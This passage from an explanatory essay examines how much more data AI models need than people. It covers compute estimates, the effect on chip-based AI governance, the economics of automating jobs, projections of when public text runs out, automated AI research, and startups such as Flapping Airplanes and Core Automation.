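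He adds that nearly all these methods save data by using more computation. For example, in synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns to write companions to the documents it has read. Yang and colleagues tried this on networks with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. It gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. If such improvements follow the data term of the refitted Chinchilla formula, a gain of that size is equivalent to having about four times as much text. To get it, the developer has to match up the documents, train the model that writes the companions, and generate the companions.

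Does the arithmetic support him? A 15-trillion-token model gets about 110,000 times as much text as a 13-year-old. Suppose that code and other languages account for as much of this as they possibly could, which leaves 1,900-fold. Suppose also that the largest saving from extra computation (12.9-fold) and the largest from made-up training data (1.8-fold) both carry over to full scale and don't overlap at all. Then

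$$\frac{1{,}900}{12.9 \times 1.8} \approx 80$$

An 80-fold gap could well be due to all the facts that are in a model's training data but that a teenager doesn't know. So most of the gap may come from an unfair comparison. But the calculation uses the figures most favourable to Knoche throughout. Real training sets are mostly English, the larger saving comes from experiments on 100 million tokens, and better starting parameters may remove the smaller saving. If we accept both savings but not the equal split between languages, the gap is still nearly 5,000-fold.

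An unfair starting point also can't explain why a model needs so much teaching for each additional skill after pre-training. And combining ingredients that work separately can take a long time. Knoche himself says nobody has built a world model general enough for a language model to train in.

Knoche has made a testable prediction. He puts the chance at about 60 per cent that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent that plans in a learned simulator, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Two years of nonstop driving is 17,500 hours, about 1/460 of the roughly 8 million hours that Waymo's cars have driven. The network would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer, and Knoche concedes that some ideas are still missing for a system that learns to drive exactly as a teenager does.

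### The gaming-card dispute

Byrnes also expects a system that learns like a person, but with a tiny fraction of the computing power used today. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card will be enough to train the system and to run it. A good gaming card does about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so we can work out what must be true for his guess to be right. As in Cotra's estimate, the table assumes that growing up takes $10^9$ seconds, or 32 years, and that the card never idles.

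| Useful operations a second in a brain | Total for growing up | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 1.6 years |
| $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ | 16 years |
| $10^{15}$ (Cotra's figure) | $10^{24}$ | 160 years |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 16,000 years |

The guess fails if Cotra's figure is right, but it holds if the brain does closer to $10^{13}$ useful operations a second, or if the system doesn't need training equivalent to a whole human upbringing.

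Memory is a second obstacle. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes doesn't accept that every synapse is equivalent to a parameter. He points out that engineers describe a transistor with a physical model that has 22 parameters, although in a computer it only has to be on or off. Much of what happens in a brain cell may likewise be irrelevant to thinking. Other researchers have found opposing evidence. They needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. But the simulation included everything the cell does, whether or not the brain uses it.

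Knoche replies that training is unlikely to take less than 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can do. The methods he surveyed mostly need more computation per example, and the system would have a lot to learn, including language, physics and how people behave. Byrnes could answer that those methods all come from existing deep learning, while he is predicting a different algorithm. Brains, for example, keep changing as they think, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

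The data gap doesn't settle this question, because it concerns how many examples a learner needs, not how much work it does on each. Byrnes says that sample efficiency isn't the main reason for his guess. He relies mostly on his views about which computations the brain performs, which are much harder for an outsider to check.

The answer matters because many plans for governing AI rely on the fact that training a powerful model takes thousands of specialized chips, which governments can count, tax or refuse to export. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. One gaming graphics card would take about 1,600 years to perform that many. If the same card could train a human-level system in two years, the run would use about an 800th of the threshold, and no regulator would notice it.

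Knoche concludes the opposite. If data efficiency requires more computation, as he believes, a discovery in this field won't make controls on chips irrelevant, at least for training. He is less confident that controls would still matter for running a finished model, which might well fit on a consumer graphics card. Such a copy could do harm, though he doubts it could improve itself much on the same card.

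Even if Byrnes is right, a company with 100,000 chips could use the same algorithm to train much larger systems or run many more copies, so the strongest systems would probably still be in large data centres. But hardware controls couldn't stop everyone else from having weaker ones.

### One expensive education, many copies

Among people who take the gap seriously, Patel gives the best argument for ignoring it. He imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read every public program on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take more than a lifetime and the graduate could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model on the same code in a few months, then run as many copies as it has chips for.

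We can write the argument as an inequality. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of collecting the data and training the model on a task, $w$ a worker's yearly wage, $r$ the yearly cost of running the model in that worker's place, and $N$ the number of worker-years for which the task stays the same. Automation pays if

$$F < N \, (w - r)$$

Suppose teaching a model one job costs \$100 million ($F$), a worker in that job earns \$60,000 a year, and running the model in the worker's place costs \$10,000 a year. The company breaks even after replacing 2,000 worker-years of labor. A common office job done by 100,000 people provides that much in about a week. But if only 50 people do a job, and it changes every five years, it provides only 250 worker-years ($N$) and automating it loses money. A model that needed a hundredth of the data could bring $F$ down to as little as \$1 million and the break-even point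 to 20 worker-years, which would make that job worth automating too. On this account, sample efficiency determines how rare or changeable a job can be and still be worth automating.

Inefficient learning matters even less when practice data is easy to generate. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Knoche calculates that it trained on 18 years' worth of games between people, then on about 13,300 years' worth of games against versions of itself. All of this self-play took 44 days.

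Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, thinks the concern with sample efficiency leads the field in the wrong direction. In a reply to Patel, he compared it to spending a career correcting one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. He accepts the brain as proof that efficient learning is possible, but not that the most interesting AI will learn that way, and he thinks the research needed to get there might cost \$100 trillion. He is certain that models built with existing technology will transform a great deal in the meantime. Patel agreed that it makes sense to keep scaling what works, but replied that differences between models and people still show what remains to be solved. He added that if inefficient models are already this useful, efficient ones that can also be copied and run at high speed would be far stranger.

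Patel also doubts that enough jobs stay the same for long enough. Some did, such as those of bank tellers and travel agents, and machines took over much of that work well before language models. Other jobs involve problems every day that are quite unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more productive.

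A model can partly get round this difficulty by looking things up, keeping notes and holding a very long document in its input. This lets it adapt to a new employer without any change to its parameters. Knoche thinks systems of this kind could probably automate much white-collar work, though he also suspects that learning through parameter changes isn't far off. He may be right about work in which everything important fits into notes, but some jobs depend on knowledge that a colleague's handover document leaves out.

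### The record of 2025 and 2026

Models have improved very quickly at mathematics and software, which would be surprising if the amount of data they need were a firm limit on what they could do. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, Google DeepMind's programs scored 28 points out of 42. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary English, kept to the pupils' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours, and scored 35, enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

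To compare models with people on longer work, the research organization METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's first study of this kind, in March 2025, the best model reached that success rate on tasks that took people about an hour, and this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer models can do much longer tasks. The method favours tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, which are also the easiest to train for.

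These gains support the fourth position on the first target, but they aren't evidence that models now learn from less data. Patel sees little sign that training itself has become more efficient over the last few years, and attributes most of the improvement to more and better data. His view is hard to check because companies don't publish how many examples or attempts each new model needed to reach a given level. Learning *within* a conversation has clearly improved, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed.

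Robotics, by contrast, has no ready-made collection of data to start from. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* that the company microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. If each films for an hour a day, they record 7.3 million hours a year, or the waking hours of about 80 childhoods. If current methods work well only where data are plentiful or a program can check the results, it isn't surprising that robots still can't do the open-ended work Patel has in mind.

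This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. When a company raises money to collect data, that shows what its investors believe is scarce, but it is little evidence of how fast robots are improving. Robots also have other problems, such as poor hands and motors that wear out, and a factory can tolerate far fewer mistakes than someone drafting an email.

Some robots do learn from very little data. Dina (2026), in *Machenta's $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data*, describes Machenta, a start-up that wants to teach a robot each task from a single demonstration. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a 2025 paper by Machenta's Edward Johns and colleagues at Imperial College London, describes a method that splits every task into two steps, bringing the hand into position and then handling the object. For each new object, the robot looked up the most similar demonstration and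 adapted it. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting tasks made learning about ten times as efficient as training one network to do everything. People taught the robot 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of demonstration.

The tasks were short, and the researchers had decided in advance how a task divides into steps. The result therefore resembles EMPA's success at video games, where a well-chosen assumption replaced a lot of data. It shows that robots can learn some jobs despite a shortage of data, but it doesn't give them a general way to learn.

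Robots have also benefited from data unrelated to robotics, as many now start from a pre-trained language model. But Gwern notes that training on robot data has so far not improved performance on other tasks. This counts against the view that models lack common sense because they have no body.

### How much text is left

Developers can ignore the data gap in language only as long as they have more text to train on. In the best-known projection, Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people was worth about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for poor quality and for the possibility of training on good text more than once. The true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

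A rough check gives similar dates. Qwen 3, released in April 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets grow two and a half times a year from there, the time until they reach 300 trillion is

$$\frac{\ln(300/36)}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

which means the second half of 2027. With 100 trillion tokens the date would already have passed, in mid-2026, and with 1,000 trillion it would be late in 2028. So a tenfold error in the size of the stock moves the date by only two and a half years.

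If developers kept scaling at the same rate, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency would therefore also postpone the shortage by only two and a half years. To keep growing its models, a company would need another tenfold improvement every two and a half years. The best results so far, achieved at small scale, amount to one tenfold improvement.

These projections have a poor record. An earlier version of the study, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and that training on the same text several times still helps. The estimates also leave out text generated by models and private text, such as emails and company documents, which developers can't simply download.

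Running out of text wouldn't stop the kind of progress seen in mathematics and software, where developers increasingly rely on tasks with checkable answers and models can produce unlimited new solutions. It would do the most harm in subjects like history and much of law, where skill depends on what people have written and no program can check the result. Developers would then have to pay experts for new material or find a way for models to learn more from existing text.

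### Letting AI look for the method

Patel says the large AI companies plan to automate AI research and then leave the automated researchers to solve sample efficiency. A researcher doesn't need to have an ability in order to study it, so the plan isn't circular just because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. People who can't fly designed aeroplanes, and an inefficient learner with enough time and experiments can still find out how to learn from less data.

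Current models are also better suited to this search than to most research, because data efficiency can be measured automatically. The NanoGPT Slowrun does this by fixing the training text and recording the loss on new text. Its longest entry took about $10^{21}$ operations, so the computation used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model would be enough for some 38,000 experiments of that size. Automated researchers could read all the results, which no human team could do.

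People want more than a low loss on a small collection of text, however. Several promising methods lost their advantage when researchers used more text or better starting parameters, and an automated search with a narrow target would find thousands like them. Checking that a method still works at full scale takes a full-size training run, and even a rich company can afford only a few. Judging whether a network has learned a lasting, general skill is even harder to automate.

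Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* what happens if automated researchers remain inefficient learners. It expects the first AI systems that match people at AI research to run in more copies and think faster, but to generalize less well and need more data to learn. These weaknesses would slow them down, but progress can still speed up if every stage takes longer by the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, the series becomes 18, 9, 4.5 and so on, and the total is 36 months.

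The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought has reasons to expect that the handicap won't grow like this, mainly that reinforcement learning can already produce better data than humans do and that a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. Both reasons are strongest for tasks where a program can check the answer.

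Even a perfect method might not spread quickly to the rest of the economy. Better sample efficiency would reduce the practice an AI system needs to become good at running a hospital, negotiating a treaty or managing a building site, but the system would still need some. AI companies have few records of how people do these things, so they would have to let their systems learn on the job, at the pace of the work.

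### Companies founded to close the gap

Investors have begun to bet large sums on the first and third positions. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025 by Aidan Smith and the brothers Asher and Ben Spector, raised \$180 million in January 2026. It wants to train models without most of the internet. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models, and it is willing to change the loss function and even replace gradient descent.

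Nine months later, Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, puts its value at four times the January figure. The company announced the amount it raised, but the valuation comes from a Bloomberg report (EconoTimes, *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation*, 2026).

UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes only one piece of technical work by the company, a "megakernel", which is software that lets one graphics processor train a model, run it and play video games within a single program, so the processor spends less time idle. This saves computing time, which would help with expensive experiments, but it doesn't reduce the data a model needs. Asher Spector has said that a model a million times as efficient with data would be about a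 million times easier to deploy in the economy. That is true only if data make up nearly the whole cost. In the earlier example, if \$60 million of the \$100 million goes on data, free data would still leave \$40 million to pay, and the break-even point would fall from 2,000 worker-years to 800.

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and founded Core Automation. The Decoder reported that he was seeking \$500 million to \$1 billion and wanted to build models that learn continuously from experience and need a hundredth of the data. That saving would reduce the data gap between a 15-trillion-token model and a 13-year-old from 110,000-fold to 1,100-fold. By April, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company was developing learning algorithms to go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and had decided to start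 by automating its own research. It is therefore trying the large companies' two-step plan on a smaller scale, with both steps at once.

Neither company appears to have published a measured saving in data to set beside the Slowrun's.
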